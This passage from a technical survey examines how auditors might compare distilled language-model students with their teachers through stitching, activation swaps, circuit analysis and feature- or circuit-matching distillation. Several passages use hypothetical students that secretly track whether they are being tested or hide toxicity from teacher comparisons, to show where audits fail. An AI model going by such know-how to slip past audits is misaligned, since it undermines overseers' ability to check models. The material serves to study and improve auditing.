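Agreement also fell faster for the copy with a different random start than for the receiver itself, so a moderate drop does not prove that two networks use different cues. Ordinary image networks each have their own blind spots for noise-like images, and networks trained to resist adversarial attacks agreed more with each other. Athanasiadis and colleagues tested only image classifiers and had no independent measure of true similarity. Applying the method to language models would also need a new way to make x′, because text tokens are discrete and cannot change gradually as pixels can.

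### Swapping activations in both directions

Stitching replaces the receiver's whole activation. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, instead swaps only the part that drives a behaviour. The method learns a rotation Q for each model, along with an overall scale, so that the first k coordinates of Qh hold the information behind the behaviour and the rest hold everything else. To intervene on model B, it takes the first k coordinates from model A and the rest from B, then rotates back:

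new h_B = Q_B⁻¹ [ first k of Q_A h_A ; remaining coordinates of Q_B h_B ]

In the main experiments, small networks read 1 to 20 object tokens and then had to produce the same number of response tokens. If A has read five objects and B three, a successful swap makes B produce five responses. Grant trained the rotations on swaps in both directions and on swaps within each model. The score is the share of new swaps that produce the predicted behaviour in whichever direction did worse.

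For two recurrent networks of the same design, the swap needed about four dimensions, while ordinary stitching was almost perfect with a rank-2 matrix. Grant argues that stitching was easier because the map can use directions in the sender that don't affect the sender's own behaviour, and because it needs to find only one workable activation for each outcome. In a swap, the transferred part has to work alongside the rest of B's activation, which stays in place.

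The method also distinguished a recurrent network from a transformer that did the same task. The recurrent network carries a running count forward, while earlier work had found that such transformers recompute the count at every step. CKA between their hidden states was fairly high, but swaps between the two networks mostly failed.

In one experiment, Grant fine-tuned some versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a distilled student, to be toxic and others to be nontoxic. The experiment compared these versions with each other, not with the teacher. Swaps between two toxic versions succeeded more often than swaps between a toxic and a nontoxic version, but swaps between two nontoxic versions did not succeed significantly more often than the mixed swaps. An auditor with a safe teacher would be comparing the student with a known nontoxic model, and in this experiment that comparison would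 not have exposed a toxic model.

Most of Grant's models were tiny, and the method cannot guarantee that the first k coordinates exclude irrelevant activity. Still, it comes closer than stitching to the fourth level of sharing in the opening section, where matching components have the same causal role. *Causal Distillation for Language Models* (2021) uses similar swaps on an actual teacher and student, but as a training objective.

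### Stitching between language models

None of these stitching studies joined a teacher to its own distilled student. The nearest evidence comes from *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, in which Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined language models of different sizes from the same family in both directions. They fitted affine maps by a form of direct matching, with an added term that encouraged the maps for the two directions to undo each other. The table gives the average next-token loss on web text in nats, where lower is better.

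| Sender → receiver | Sender alone | Receiver alone | Joined | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M → 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 0.85 |
| Pythia 160M → 70M | 3.14 | 3.60 | 4.21 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 small → medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 0.31 |
| GPT-2 medium → small | 2.77 | 3.07 | 3.35 | 0.28 |
| Gemma 2 2B → 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 9B → 2B | 2.36 | 2.52 | 2.73 | 0.21 |

Chen and colleagues take the results as support for a weak form of universality, in which models trained on the same data share many features. The GPT-2 figures fit that reading well. Joining the small model's lower layers to the medium model's upper layers gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as the small model's 3.07. The penalty of 0.31 therefore probably reflects the small model's limitations more than a mismatch between the two models.

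The Gemma figures are less encouraging, because the joined model's loss of 3.28 was far worse than that of either model alone. The penalty of 0.92 nats multiplies perplexity, roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between, by 2.5. The smaller model's narrower activations account for only part of this, since mapping the 9B model's activations down to the 2B model's width and back raised the loss by 0.30. Much of the remaining gap must come from differences in what the two models compute by that layer, or from relationships that an affine map cannot capture.

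Better lower layers did not improve the weaker model in any of the three pairs, unlike in the experiments by Bansal and colleagues. The difference may come from how the map was fitted, since Bansal and colleagues trained theirs on the task.

A distilled student might match its teacher better than these models match each other, because it learned from the teacher's outputs. It might also match worse, for example if it started from another developer's model and learned from a different kind of text.

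Kotama and colleagues used a small trained adapter to join two language models from different families, the recurrent model RWKV and a Pythia transformer. Both had 32 layers, the same activation width and the same tokenizer, which made joining them easier. With the first 5 layers from Pythia and the remaining 27 from RWKV, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from that of RWKV alone. But no combination matched Pythia, the better of the two models, and predictions became much worse on Wikipedia text, which the adapter was not trained on.

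An auditor can test some compressed models without fitting a map. For example, a quantized model's activations can go straight into the original's later layers. The same test is worth trying on a student that inherited its teacher's weights and width. A low penalty without a map would be much stronger evidence than a low penalty with one. If the penalty were high, the auditor would learn only that the coordinates had changed, and could then fit a map.

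### What the penalty means for an audit

A low penalty means that, on the inputs tested, the sender's layer supplies enough information for the receiver to produce the right outputs. If the map came from direct matching, the sender's activations also approximately predict the receiver's, which is a good reason to try translating a probe or a refusal direction. Neither result shows that the sender computed the information by the same steps as the receiver, so claims about circuits still need separate tests.

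A low penalty gives even less support to a claim that a feature is absent. In the earlier example, where only the student's hidden layer tracked whether the model was being tested, the penalty is zero in both directions because neither model's later layers used that information. The distance that remains after matching the teacher's activations directly to the student's would reveal the feature, because nothing in the teacher predicts it. An auditor should report that distance along with the penalty, and check what the unexplained part of the student's activations responds to.

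A high penalty after task training is evidence that the receiver's later layers cannot use the sender's representation, at least through a linear map. The auditor should expect translated tools to fail until tests on the student show otherwise. But the training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues got the most stable results by starting from the direct-matching solution. The auditor can also stitch the receiver to itself to check whether the training procedure can find a map known to exist. A weak sender may also cause the penalty, so the auditor should compare the joined model's error with the sender's as well as the receiver's.

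Several controls make a low penalty more informative:

- **An untrained sender.** If a random network does nearly as well as the student, the map is doing the work. This is most likely at early layers.
- **Clustered noise.** If labelled clusters of random vectors do as well as the student, the task has too few outcomes to test anything but separability.
- **A restricted map.** Direct matching or a pure rotation leaves the map less freedom to invent useful activations. Limiting its rank is not enough, since a map of rank 2 was sufficient in Grant's counting task.
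- **Inputs where cues conflict.** For refusal, these are requests whose wording and harmfulness point in opposite directions. Some should be in the data used to fit the map, since otherwise it may pick up the wrong cue from a student that represents both. The rest should be in the test set, scored separately so that ordinary prompts do not hide the failures.

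## Circuits compared in teachers and their distilled students

Researchers can check whether a student follows the same steps as its teacher by finding the circuit for one task in each model and comparing the parts. Haskins and Adams made the most detailed comparison, between GPT-2 (12 layers, 124 million parameters) and DistilGPT-2 (6 layers, 82 million parameters), which Hugging Face distilled from GPT-2. A later study of the same pair found that one circuit had moved to earlier layers and another had collapsed. Hugging Face probably built DistilGPT-2 from copies of six of GPT-2's layers, which would be a simpler explanation for much of what both studies found.

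### The number-sequence circuit

The main task was to predict the fourth number in sequences like those in the opening section. The average logit difference was 6.11 for GPT-2 and 3.75 for DistilGPT-2. This means GPT-2 typically made the right number about 450 times as likely as the last number in the prompt, and DistilGPT-2 made it about 43 times as likely.

Haskins and Adams found each circuit by working through the layers backward and then forward, keeping each head and MLP that met their 20% ablation threshold. They then used path patching, which blocks the connection between two components instead of removing a whole component. They checked the result by ablating everything outside the circuit, which lowered the logit difference by 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. Ablating the circuit lowered the difference to about −0.3 in both models, meaning that the wrong number had a slightly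 higher logit than the correct one.

A network can contain several valid circuits for one behaviour, so the stability of the search matters. When the researchers varied the threshold from 10% to 30%, the circuit's size stayed between 28 and 30 components. This must be the teacher's circuit, because it includes 10 or 11 MLPs and the student has only six.

The researchers worked out each head's role from its attention pattern, matched heads between the models by hand, and checked the roles with activation patching and probes. The table shows how much the logit difference fell when they ablated each head. Layers and heads are numbered from zero, so head 9.1 is the second head in the tenth layer.

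| Role | Teacher's head | Student's head | Drop in teacher | Drop in student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relates each number to earlier ones | 4.4 | 2.4 | 33% (2.0 logits) | 88% (3.3 logits) |
| Moves the numbers' information to the last token | 7.11 | 3.11 | 42% (2.5) | 73% (2.7) |
| Finds the next number (the successor head) | 9.1 | 4.1 | 35% (2.1) | 78% (2.9) |
| Attends to earlier mentions of similar items | 1.5 | None found | 28% (1.7) | – |

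The student's successor head was more specialised than the matching head in the teacher. The teacher's head placed the right number among its five most favoured tokens in 87% of prompts, but it also placed the last number given among them in 59% of prompts. For the student's head, the figures were 97% and 4%.

Two of the teacher's MLPs, 9 and 10, helped compute the next number. The student's MLP 4 resembled both, with cosine similarities of 0.63 and 0.69. Haskins and Adams concluded that it had merged their functions. The teacher's MLP 8 slightly favoured repeating the last number, and they found no similar component in the student.

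### Heavier reliance on single components

Each matched head mattered more in the student than in the teacher. Haskins and Adams attribute this to the student's lack of backups, and one of their patching experiments supports that explanation. In the teacher, heads 4.4 and 4.10 both restored much of the lost performance, but in the student only head 2.4 did.

Percentages make the gap between the student and the teacher look larger than it is, because the student started with a lower logit difference. Removing the head that moves information to the last token reduced the logit difference by 73% in the student and 42% in the teacher, but the reductions were almost equal in logits. The gap in logits was larger for the other two heads.

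The researchers also ablated every component of three teacher–student pairs in turn and averaged the drops:

| Pair | Heads and MLPs (teacher, student) | Mean drop in teacher | Mean drop in student |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DistilGPT-2 | 156, 78 | 3.1% | 12.2% |
| BERT, DistilBERT | 156, 78 | 6.3% | 16.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Minitron-4B | 1,056, 528 | 0.8% | 2.2% |

DistilGPT-2's average is four times its teacher's. Sharing the same work among half as many components would double the average, and the student's lower starting point multiplies it by about 1.6, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 unexplained. Having fewer components to share the work is a real weakness, but the effect of the lower starting point comes only from how the average is calculated.

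The Llama pair gives better evidence, because Minitron did slightly better than its teacher on the task, with a logit difference of 4.87 against 4.18. Eight of Minitron's components reduced performance by at least 20% when removed, compared with two of the teacher's. Those two were the MLPs in the first two layers, which were also essential in Minitron, and the student's other six were all in its last three layers. At a threshold of 10%, the difference nearly disappears, since the reported percentages correspond to 12 components in the student and 10 in the teacher. On short factual questions, they correspond to 10 and 7.

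The BERT percentages are hard to interpret because neither model was good at the task. On a sample of 384 prompts, DistilBERT's logit difference was −0.17 before any ablation, so it gave the wrong number a higher logit than the right one.

Haskins and Adams suggest that students with this heavier reliance may also cope worse with unfamiliar inputs. Their ablations don't test that, because ablation removes components and an unfamiliar input leaves them all in place. The finding is more relevant to later changes to the student, such as fine-tuning or quantization. If the teacher's refusals depended on several heads and the student's on one, damage to that head could stop the student from refusing. Nobody has shown this for refusal in these models, but an auditor could test it by ablating the student's heads one at a time.

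### The alignment score

Matching heads by hand is too slow for large models, so Haskins and Adams also devised a score that a program can compute:

A = (1/n) Σ S · ( 1 − | I_T − I_S | )

The sum runs over the teacher's n attention heads and MLPs. The program pairs each one with the most similar student component of the same type, and it can pair several teacher components with the same student component. S is the similarity of the pair's activations, and I_T and I_S are the influences of the teacher and student components. A component's influence is the drop in logit difference when it is ablated, divided by the largest such drop in the same model. A pair scores 1 if the activations match perfectly and both components are equally influential.

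| Pair and task | Alignment | Teacher's logit difference | Student's logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama and Minitron, factual questions | 0.981 | 3.24 | 2.53 |
| Llama and Minitron, numbers | 0.978 | 4.18 | 4.87 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, numbers | 0.945 | 6.12 | 3.92 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, number words | 0.940 | 3.85 | −1.68 |
| GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2, indirect objects | 0.918 | 3.16 | −0.54 |
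| BERT and DistilBERT, numbers | 0.887 | 0.72 | −0.17 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, indirect objects | 0.880 | 3.15 | 1.35 |
| BERT and DistilBERT, number words | 0.841 | −0.08 | −0.73 |
| GPT-2 and DistilBERT, numbers | 0.765 | 6.12 | −0.17 |

In the number-word task, the sequence is written as "four, five, six". In the indirect-object task, the model must complete a sentence such as "After Mary and John reached the café, John handed some tea to" with "Mary". DistilGPT-2 rates the wrong answer above the right one on average in both tasks, but its alignment scores are 0.940 and 0.918.

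A student that can't do a task has not kept a working mechanism for it, so a high score for that student points to a problem with the score. Haskins and Adams instead take these mismatches as evidence that performance can hide what happens inside a model, which is true in general.

Averaging over all components is a problem because most of GPT-2's 156 components have little to do with any one task. Two idle components differ very little in influence, so pairing them gives a score of about S. Suppose 10 components are critical and all score zero, while the other 146 are idle and each score 0.95. The alignment is then 146 × 0.95 / 156, or 0.89. The student could lose the entire circuit and still score higher than the BERT pair did on any task.

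A single important difference between teacher and student has little effect on the overall average score. In BERT, the activations of the teacher's MLP 11 and the student's MLP 5 had a cosine similarity of 0.93, but ablating them lowered performance by 77% in the teacher and 5% in the student. The formula penalises this mismatch, but even a score of zero for the pair would lower the average by only about 0.006.

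Dividing by the largest drop in each model also hides differences in the absolute size of the effects. If the most important head contributes 2 logits in the teacher and 0.1 in the student, both have an influence of 1. The formula therefore compares how influence is distributed within each model and ignores whether the student's components contribute enough to produce the right answer.

GPT-2 and DistilBERT are not teacher and student and process text differently, yet they scored 0.765, so a score of 0.9 is less impressive than it looks. The score also appears to depend on the number of prompts. With 100 prompts, the GPT-2 teacher–student pair scored 0.865 on the number task instead of 0.945. Changing how the program matched components and scaled their influence moved that score between 0.81 and 0.95. The three teacher–student pairs stayed in the same order throughout, so the score may be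 more useful for ranking students than for setting a pass mark.

As a check, Haskins and Adams added increasing amounts of random noise to the student's activations, and the score fell to about 0.2. This shows the score responds to widespread damage. But noise disrupts idle and important components alike, so the experiment doesn't test whether the score would detect the loss of a few critical heads.

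Weighting each pair by the teacher's influence, I_T, would be an easy improvement. In the example with 10 critical components, it would bring the score close to zero. Haskins and Adams suggest a similar change, restricting the comparison to the most influential components, but they do so to save computing time. They also recommend using the score mainly to choose between students with similar task performance, which would avoid the worst cases in the table.

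### One task kept and another lost

Nabeelah Faumi and Deshan Sumanathilaka studied the same two models in *What Survives Distillation?* and got opposite results on two tasks, the indirect-object task and greater-than. They used 1,000 prompts for each. A greater-than prompt, such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", should continue with a number above 32.

On the greater-than task, GPT-2 gave the valid numbers a total probability of 0.855 and DistilGPT-2 gave them 0.750, or 87.7% as much. On the indirect-object task, GPT-2 predicted the right name 94.8% of the time and DistilGPT-2 35.2%. Chance is 50%, so DistilGPT-2 was systematically predicting the wrong name. It may predict whichever name appears more often, as "John" does in the example, but Faumi and Sumanathilaka did not test this.

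They use the failure to argue that aggregate measures can miss the loss of a circuit. DistilGPT-2's perplexity on simple stories was 52% higher than its teacher's (17.6 against 11.5), but this difference does not show which abilities it lost. However, a direct test of the task reveals the failure, so an auditor could have found it without circuit analysis.

| | Haskins and Adams | Faumi and Sumanathilaka |
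|---|---|---|
| Student's logit difference on indirect objects | −0.54 | −0.47 |
| Student's heads for indirect objects | Several matches, some much weaker than in the teacher | No head that selects the right name |
| Student's match for the teacher's head 9.1 | Head 4.1, in the number task | Head 4.1, in the greater-than task |
| Explanation | Students merge, reorganise and drop components | Circuits survive if they fit in the student's depth |

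The two studies agree on the student's behaviour and on the match for the teacher's head 9.1, which attends to the starting year in the greater-than task. Its attention patterns had an average correlation of 0.945 with those of the student's head 4.1. Faumi and Sumanathilaka concluded that the student had actively remapped the comparison from layer 9 to layer 4. They acknowledge that they did not test the full causal chain behind the greater-than answer, so the evidence for the rest of that circuit is weaker.

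Faumi and Sumanathilaka attribute the indirect-object failure to the student's lack of depth. Kevin Wang and co-workers found a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2. Some detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the end. Nineteen of the 26 are in layers 6 to 11. DistilGPT-2 only has layers 0 to 5, so Faumi and Sumanathilaka counted those 19 heads as structurally absent. That would be right if Hugging Face had built the student from the teacher's first six layers, but it did not.

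### Inherited weights as a simpler explanation

*Distil*, Hugging Face's training code for these students, survives in a third-party copy that includes the script for preparing DistilGPT-2. The script copies GPT-2's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11 into the student's layers 0 to 5, along with the embeddings and the output layer. Distillation then starts from these copied weights.

The code alone does not prove that Hugging Face used exactly these layers in the released version, because a developer could run the training program with other starting weights. But Hugging Face's model card for DistilGPT-2 refers readers to Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) for the training procedure. Their paper, *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT*, describes starting the student from "one layer out of two". The circuit findings also fit the script closely. This table compares the matches that Haskins and Adams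 reported with the positions where the script would have put each component.

| Teacher's component | Position after copying | Match in the student |
|---|---|---|
| Head 4.4, number detection | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Head 7.11, number mover | 3.11 | 3.11 |
| Head 9.1, successor | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Head 4.11, attends to previous token | 2.11 | 2.11 |
| Head 0.1, duplicate tokens | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Head 9.9, name mover | 4.9 | 5.2 |
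| Head 5.5, induction | Not copied | 3.10 |
| Head 1.5, similar items | Not copied | None |
| MLP 8 | Not copied | None |
| MLP 9 | MLP 4 | MLP 4 |
| MLP 10 | Not copied | MLP 4 |
| MLP 11 | MLP 5 | MLP 5 |

All three heads from the number circuit are where the script would have put them. Training a student to match its teacher's outputs does not favor keeping a head at the same index within its layer. If distillation had rebuilt each function in the right layer but at a random head, the chance of all three indices matching would be about 1 in 1,728.

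Two of the apparent exceptions also fit the pattern. Haskins and Adams matched the teacher's name mover 9.9 to the student's head 5.2, which began as a copy of another name mover, the teacher's 11.2. They matched the teacher's induction head 5.5 to the student's 3.10, which began as a copy of another induction head, the teacher's 7.10. Head 5.5 finds an earlier occurrence of the repeated name. Only the duplicate-token match seems to be a real exception.

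Most of the "remapping" is therefore probably teacher components surviving distillation. Hugging Face had copied the successor head from the teacher's layer 9 to the student's layer 4 before distillation began. Head 1.5 and MLP 8 were dropped because the script left out their layers.

Copying also helps to explain why Faumi and Sumanathilaka found a higher mean CKA when they paired layers by relative depth (0.92) than when they paired them by number (0.75). The teacher layers they list for the depth pairs are 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, the same layers as in the script, so the higher score compares each student layer with the one it was copied from. The difference is largest at the student's last layer, where CKA is 0.79 with the teacher's layer 11 but only 0.31 with the teacher's layer 5. The researchers inferred that the student had compressed the teacher's sequence of representations, but starting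 from evenly spaced copies would produce much of the same pattern.

If the student began with copies of the teacher's layers 7, 9 and 11, the claim that 19 indirect-object heads were absent does not hold, because 11 of the 19 are in those layers. Counting the earlier layers it copied, the student would have started with 15 of the circuit's 26 heads, including at least one of every type.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka mention that the student began with every other teacher layer, but they looked for the early heads under their original numbers. Of the seven student heads they patched, only the two in layer 0 began as copies of the intended teacher heads. The student's head 5.5, for example, began as a copy of the teacher's 11.5. Patching the seven heads had little effect, but because most of them began as copies of other heads, that is weak evidence about the circuit. Their measurement of each layer's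 direct contribution to the answer doesn't depend on head numbers. No student layer contributed more than 0.017 logits, compared with 2.74 for the teacher's layer 9, so the circuit clearly no longer worked.

Something other than missing head types must have stopped it. Removing layers may have broken the connections between heads. In the teacher, induction heads in layers 5 and 6 can pass information to the heads in layers 7 and 8 that steer attention away from the repeated name. The student's copies of both types came from the teacher's layer 7 and are both in layer 3. Heads in the same layer run in parallel, so neither can use the other's output. The three matched heads in the number circuit stayed in separate layers, in their original order. This difference could explain why only the number circuit survived, though a second route to the name movers, through duplicate-token heads, was still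 possible. Distillation may also have overwritten useful heads.

Copying the teacher's layers into the student does not explain every difference between their circuits. The successor head stopped promoting the last number. The student inherited the teacher's likely backup, head 4.10, but patching no longer showed it acting as a backup. The student's MLP 4 began as a copy of the teacher's MLP 9 but ended up slightly more similar to the teacher's MLP 10, which was never copied. These changes are better candidates for real reorganisation than the move from layer 9 to layer 4.

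In the greater-than study, patching the student's head 1.5 restored 47% of the lost probability, close to the 56% restored by patching the teacher's head 1.5, which encodes the starting year. But the student's head began as a copy of the teacher's head 2.5. Distillation may have rebuilt the function in that head, or the teacher's 2.5 may already have carried similar information. Patching the teacher's 2.5 would help to distinguish these explanations. The result is also hard to reconcile with Haskins and Adams, who found no counterpart to the teacher's 1.5 in the number task.

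Researchers could test the inheritance explanation by comparing the weights of each student layer with those of every teacher layer, since both models are public. They could also run the six copied layers before any distillation. If head 4.1 already found the next number in that model, distillation preserved the function; otherwise, distillation at least had to repair it.

### Students with other starting points

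The evidence for DistilBERT is less clear. Its script in *Distil* copies the same six layer numbers from BERT, but the matched heads don't fit that pattern. Haskins and Adams matched BERT's heads 4.2 and 4.0 to the student's 1.9 and 0.0, whereas copying would have put them at 2.2 and 2.0. The heads' functions may have moved, or the matches may be poor because DistilBERT barely does the task and its heads have less distinct roles. Of the two MLP matches, the teacher's MLP 11 with the student's MLP 5 fits the script, but the teacher's MLP 6 with the student's MLP 2 does not.

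As in GPT-2, the head for similar items had no counterpart in the student. Haskins and Adams suggest that students may generally discard this function because it isn't crucial. But BERT's version, head 1.11, is also in a layer that the script leaves out, so both students may lack the head only because the script left out those layers.

Besides training DistilBERT to match its teacher's outputs, Sanh and colleagues also added a loss that pulled the directions of its hidden states towards the teacher's. Any similarity between the two models could come from that loss or from the weights DistilBERT inherited, so it is weak evidence about the effects of distillation on outputs alone.

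Minitron also inherited its weights from its teacher. NVIDIA chose which 16 layers to keep based on how they affected accuracy on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, and used 94 billion tokens for the distillation. Haskins and Adams do not list the chosen layers, and they did not match individual heads in this pair because the full circuits would have been too complex to compare. Because Minitron inherited its weights, its high alignment scores are not evidence that a student can rebuild its teacher's circuits, and the influential components in its last three layers may be copies.

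All the students in these comparisons began with their teacher's weights, so the results may not apply to students that start from random weights or are built on another developer's model. Sanh and colleagues trained a version of DistilBERT from random weights, and its average score on a set of language tasks was 3.69 points lower. Inherited weights therefore helped performance, but the researchers did not compare circuits. Wang, Weissweiler and colleagues (2023) found that the choice of which teacher layers to copy also significantly affected the performance of BERT students distilled for particular tasks.

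To test whether copying the teacher's layers gives students the successor head, researchers could distil three students from one teacher with the same data and loss. The first could start from the teacher's layers 0, 2, 4, 7, 9 and 11, the second from a different set of layers, and the third from random weights. If the head appeared in every student that started with its layer but not in the randomly initialised one, copying would be the main cause. If it appeared in all three, distillation or the task itself would be enough to produce it. Developers can also try to transfer a circuit on purpose, as in *Circuit Distillation* (2025).

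An auditor can start with the list of layers copied from the teacher to the student. If a safety claim depends on a teacher head in a copied layer, the auditor knows which student head to ablate first. If the developer discarded that layer, the auditor has to search the whole student for a replacement. In both cases the auditor also has to test the behaviour itself, because DistilGPT-2 inherited heads of every type in the indirect-object circuit and still could not do the task.

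## Training students to match internal features or circuits

In the circuit comparisons, much of the students' resemblance to their teachers probably came from copied layers. Developers can also train a student to resemble its teacher by adding a loss that compares their internals. This has made some students' representations and attention heads more like the teacher's, but the evidence that students acquire the teacher's mechanisms comes from a few narrow tasks. The outcome depends heavily on what the loss compares, because a student can reproduce its teacher's activations without using them in the same way.

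### Feature matching

Feature matching goes back to Romero, Ballas and colleagues (2014), in *FitNets*, who wanted to train students that were deeper and thinner than their teachers. They chose a layer in each network and minimised

loss = ½ ‖ t(x) − r( s(x) ) ‖²

where t(x) is the teacher's activation vector, s(x) is the student's, and r is a small trained projection that converts the student's vector to the length of the teacher's. This loss trained r and the student's layers up to the chosen one. The researchers then dropped r and trained the whole student on the true labels and the teacher's probabilities. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, a student with about 2.5 million weights reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 90.2% for its teacher of about 9 million.

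Romero and colleagues aimed for accuracy, and their procedure does little to ensure that the student and teacher share internal mechanisms. They trained the student's 11th layer to match the teacher's 2nd, so even with a perfect match, the two networks would reach that point through very different steps. Later training also included nothing to preserve the match.

The projection also leaves the student a lot of freedom. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that the teacher's layer tracks a request's topic and whether it is harmful. Each of these students could bring the loss to zero:

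- One stores harm at a thousandth of the teacher's strength, and r multiplies it by a thousand. The student's own later layers may barely respond to it.
- One stores an exact copy of both features but decides whether to refuse by looking for alarming words. The projection reads the copy and the later layers ignore it.
- One also tracks whether the conversation looks like a test. The projection gives that feature a weight of zero.

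A probe for harm, translated through r, would work on all three students. But editing the copied harm feature would not change the second student's refusals, and the third student has a feature that the teacher lacks. If the loss also penalised errors in predicting the student's activations from the teacher's, it would at least count the extra feature as an error. The loss also does little to prevent a student from losing the harm feature altogether, because that feature accounts for so little of the teacher's variance.

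### Passing features through the teacher's later layers

A squared distance weights errors in all directions equally, even though the network's later layers are more sensitive to some directions than others. *Function-Consistent Feature Distillation* (Liu, Kan and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a teacher network that computes two intermediate numbers, m₁ and m₂, and outputs m₁⁴ + 5m₂². For one input, both numbers are 4 and the output is 336. A student with the values 4 and 3 has the same feature loss as one with 3 and 4, but the teacher's last step would produce 301 from the first student's values and 161 from the second's.

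The same effect appeared in an image classifier when its activations were moved a fixed distance in random directions. Accuracy fell by 24.4% when the direction chosen was always the one that changed the output most, and by 10.7% when it was always the one that changed the output least.

Their method keeps the ordinary feature loss and adds two others. One sends the student's features through a projection B into the teacher's later layers:

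function loss = Σₗ distance( Tₗ(t), Tₗ(B(s)) )

Here Tₗ runs the teacher from the matched layer to a later layer l, and the last term of the sum is the KL divergence between the final probabilities. The other loss sends the teacher's features through the student's later layers and compares the result with the teacher's probabilities. In effect, the two losses train the student to be stitchable to its teacher in both directions.

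To check whether this made the features more alike, Liu and colleagues trained separate classifiers only on the teacher's features, then tested them on the student's projected features. Late in the network, the classifiers were 78.4% accurate on the teacher's features. For one student, adding the function losses to the ordinary feature loss raised accuracy from 73.8% to 77.0%. Two other students gained 1.2 and 1.8 percentage points.

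This is close to what an auditor does when moving a probe from teacher to student, so the result is encouraging. However, these classifiers predicted labels that both networks had learned to predict. The function losses give little weight to directions that later layers ignore, and these may include one that represents a concept such as test awareness.

Like stitching, this method can miss that the student and teacher rely on different cues. For example, a student may copy the teacher's harm feature but refuse based on alarming words. The teacher's later layers can use the copied feature, and the other projection can map the teacher's harm feature onto the student's representation of alarming words. Both function losses could then be low on ordinary requests, where the two cues agree.

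### Causal distillation

*Causal Distillation for Language Models* uses interventions as training examples. For two texts, x₁ and x₂, the procedure is:

1. Run the teacher on x₁ and store its activations at some tokens in one or more layers.
2. Run the teacher on x₂, but replace the activations at those places with the stored ones, and record the output.
3. Make the corresponding swap in the student, using the student's own activations.
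4. Train the student to give the same output as the teacher.

The objective adds up the cross-entropy between the two outputs:

swap loss = Σ CE( T(x₂, with activations from x₁), S(x₂, with activations from x₁) )

For example, the researchers take a sentence that starts "I ate some" and ends in a blank. In each model, they replace the second token's activations with that model's own activations from a sentence about water. If the teacher then fills the blank with "pizza" and the student with "salad", training pushes the student towards "pizza". The method needs no projection, because neither model receives the other's activations.

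The teacher was the twelve-layer BERT. The students had six or three layers, started with weights copied from the teacher, and trained on about 100 million tokens. At each step, the researchers swapped the activations of one student layer at 30% of the tokens. The table compares this method with training on the standard DistilBERT losses, using the same data. GLUE is a set of language-understanding tasks. Lower perplexity is better.

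| Student | Perplexity, standard | Perplexity, with swaps | GLUE, standard | GLUE, with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 layers | 15.69 | 13.59 | 75.80 | 76.67 |
| 3 layers | 29.51 | 24.85 | 67.42 | 69.36 |

The swaps clearly helped performance, but the paper reports only task scores. It does not measure whether the students responded to new swaps as the teacher did, which would have directly tested whether they shared a mechanism.

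There are reasons to doubt that the improvement came from a matching internal mechanism. Pairing the six-layer student's early layers with the teacher's last ones raised the GLUE score by 1.0 point, slightly more than the 0.9 gained when the pairing covered every student layer, though covering every layer gave better perplexity (13.59 against 14.93). The swaps also replaced a token's whole vector, so they test how each model spreads information across tokens but not which direction within the vector holds it. If a swap covered every token in a layer, the output would be the model's normal output for x₁, the input that supplied the vectors, and the loss would reduce to ordinary distillation.

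### Circuit distillation

*Circuit Distillation* makes the most direct attempt to move a known mechanism. The teacher was an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and the students were pretrained Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. There were two tasks:

- **Entity tracking.** A text tells the model which object is in which box, and the model has to name the object in one of them. With seven boxes, guessing would score 0.14.
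- **Theory of mind.** A short story gives its characters different information, and the model has to say what one of them believes. If Tom moves Sarah's book while she is out of the room, she should still believe it is where she left it.

Earlier research had described circuits for both tasks. The researchers used patching to locate the heads involved and fine-tuned the teacher to make it better at each task. They then had to decide which student head should learn from which teacher head.

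They paired heads by ablation, measuring accuracy with and without each head h:

student's impact = accuracy(student) − accuracy(student without h)

teacher's impact = accuracy(student) − accuracy(teacher without h)

The method then paired each student head with the teacher head whose impact was closest. The student's normal accuracy appears in both impact formulas and cancels when they are compared, so the rule pairs heads whose removal leaves the two models closest in accuracy. On entity tracking, the smaller student started at 0.68 and the teacher at 0.85. A student head whose removal leaves 0.65 would be paired with a teacher head whose removal also leaves 0.65, although the student loses 3 points and the teacher loses 20. A student head whose removal has no effect would be paired with a teacher head whose removal lowers accuracy by 17 points. Even equally important heads can do different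 jobs, and the researchers call the pairing heuristic.

The training loss combines the teacher's answers with the similarity of the paired heads:

total loss = task loss + 0.5 × Σ ( 1 − CKA(student head, teacher head) )

The sum runs over the pairs, and CKA compares the heads' outputs at the last token across a batch of prompts. Training changed only the circuit heads, which make up 11% to 15% of the student's attention heads. The table gives the accuracy of the complete student after each kind of training.

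| Training | Entity tracking, 1B | Entity tracking, 3B | Theory of mind, 1B | Theory of mind, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Teacher's answers, all weights | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's probabilities, all weights | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Teacher's answers, circuit heads only | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| The same, plus CKA between random pairs | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
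| The same, plus CKA between whole layers | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| The same, plus CKA between paired heads | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

Matching paired heads gave the best student score in every column, though the teacher still scored higher, at 0.85 and 0.76. Random pairs are a weak control because forcing a head to imitate an unrelated one left every student worse than before training. Whole-layer matching is a fairer comparison. Matching paired heads beat it by 2 to 5 points, but the gain for the larger student on theory of mind was not statistically significant.

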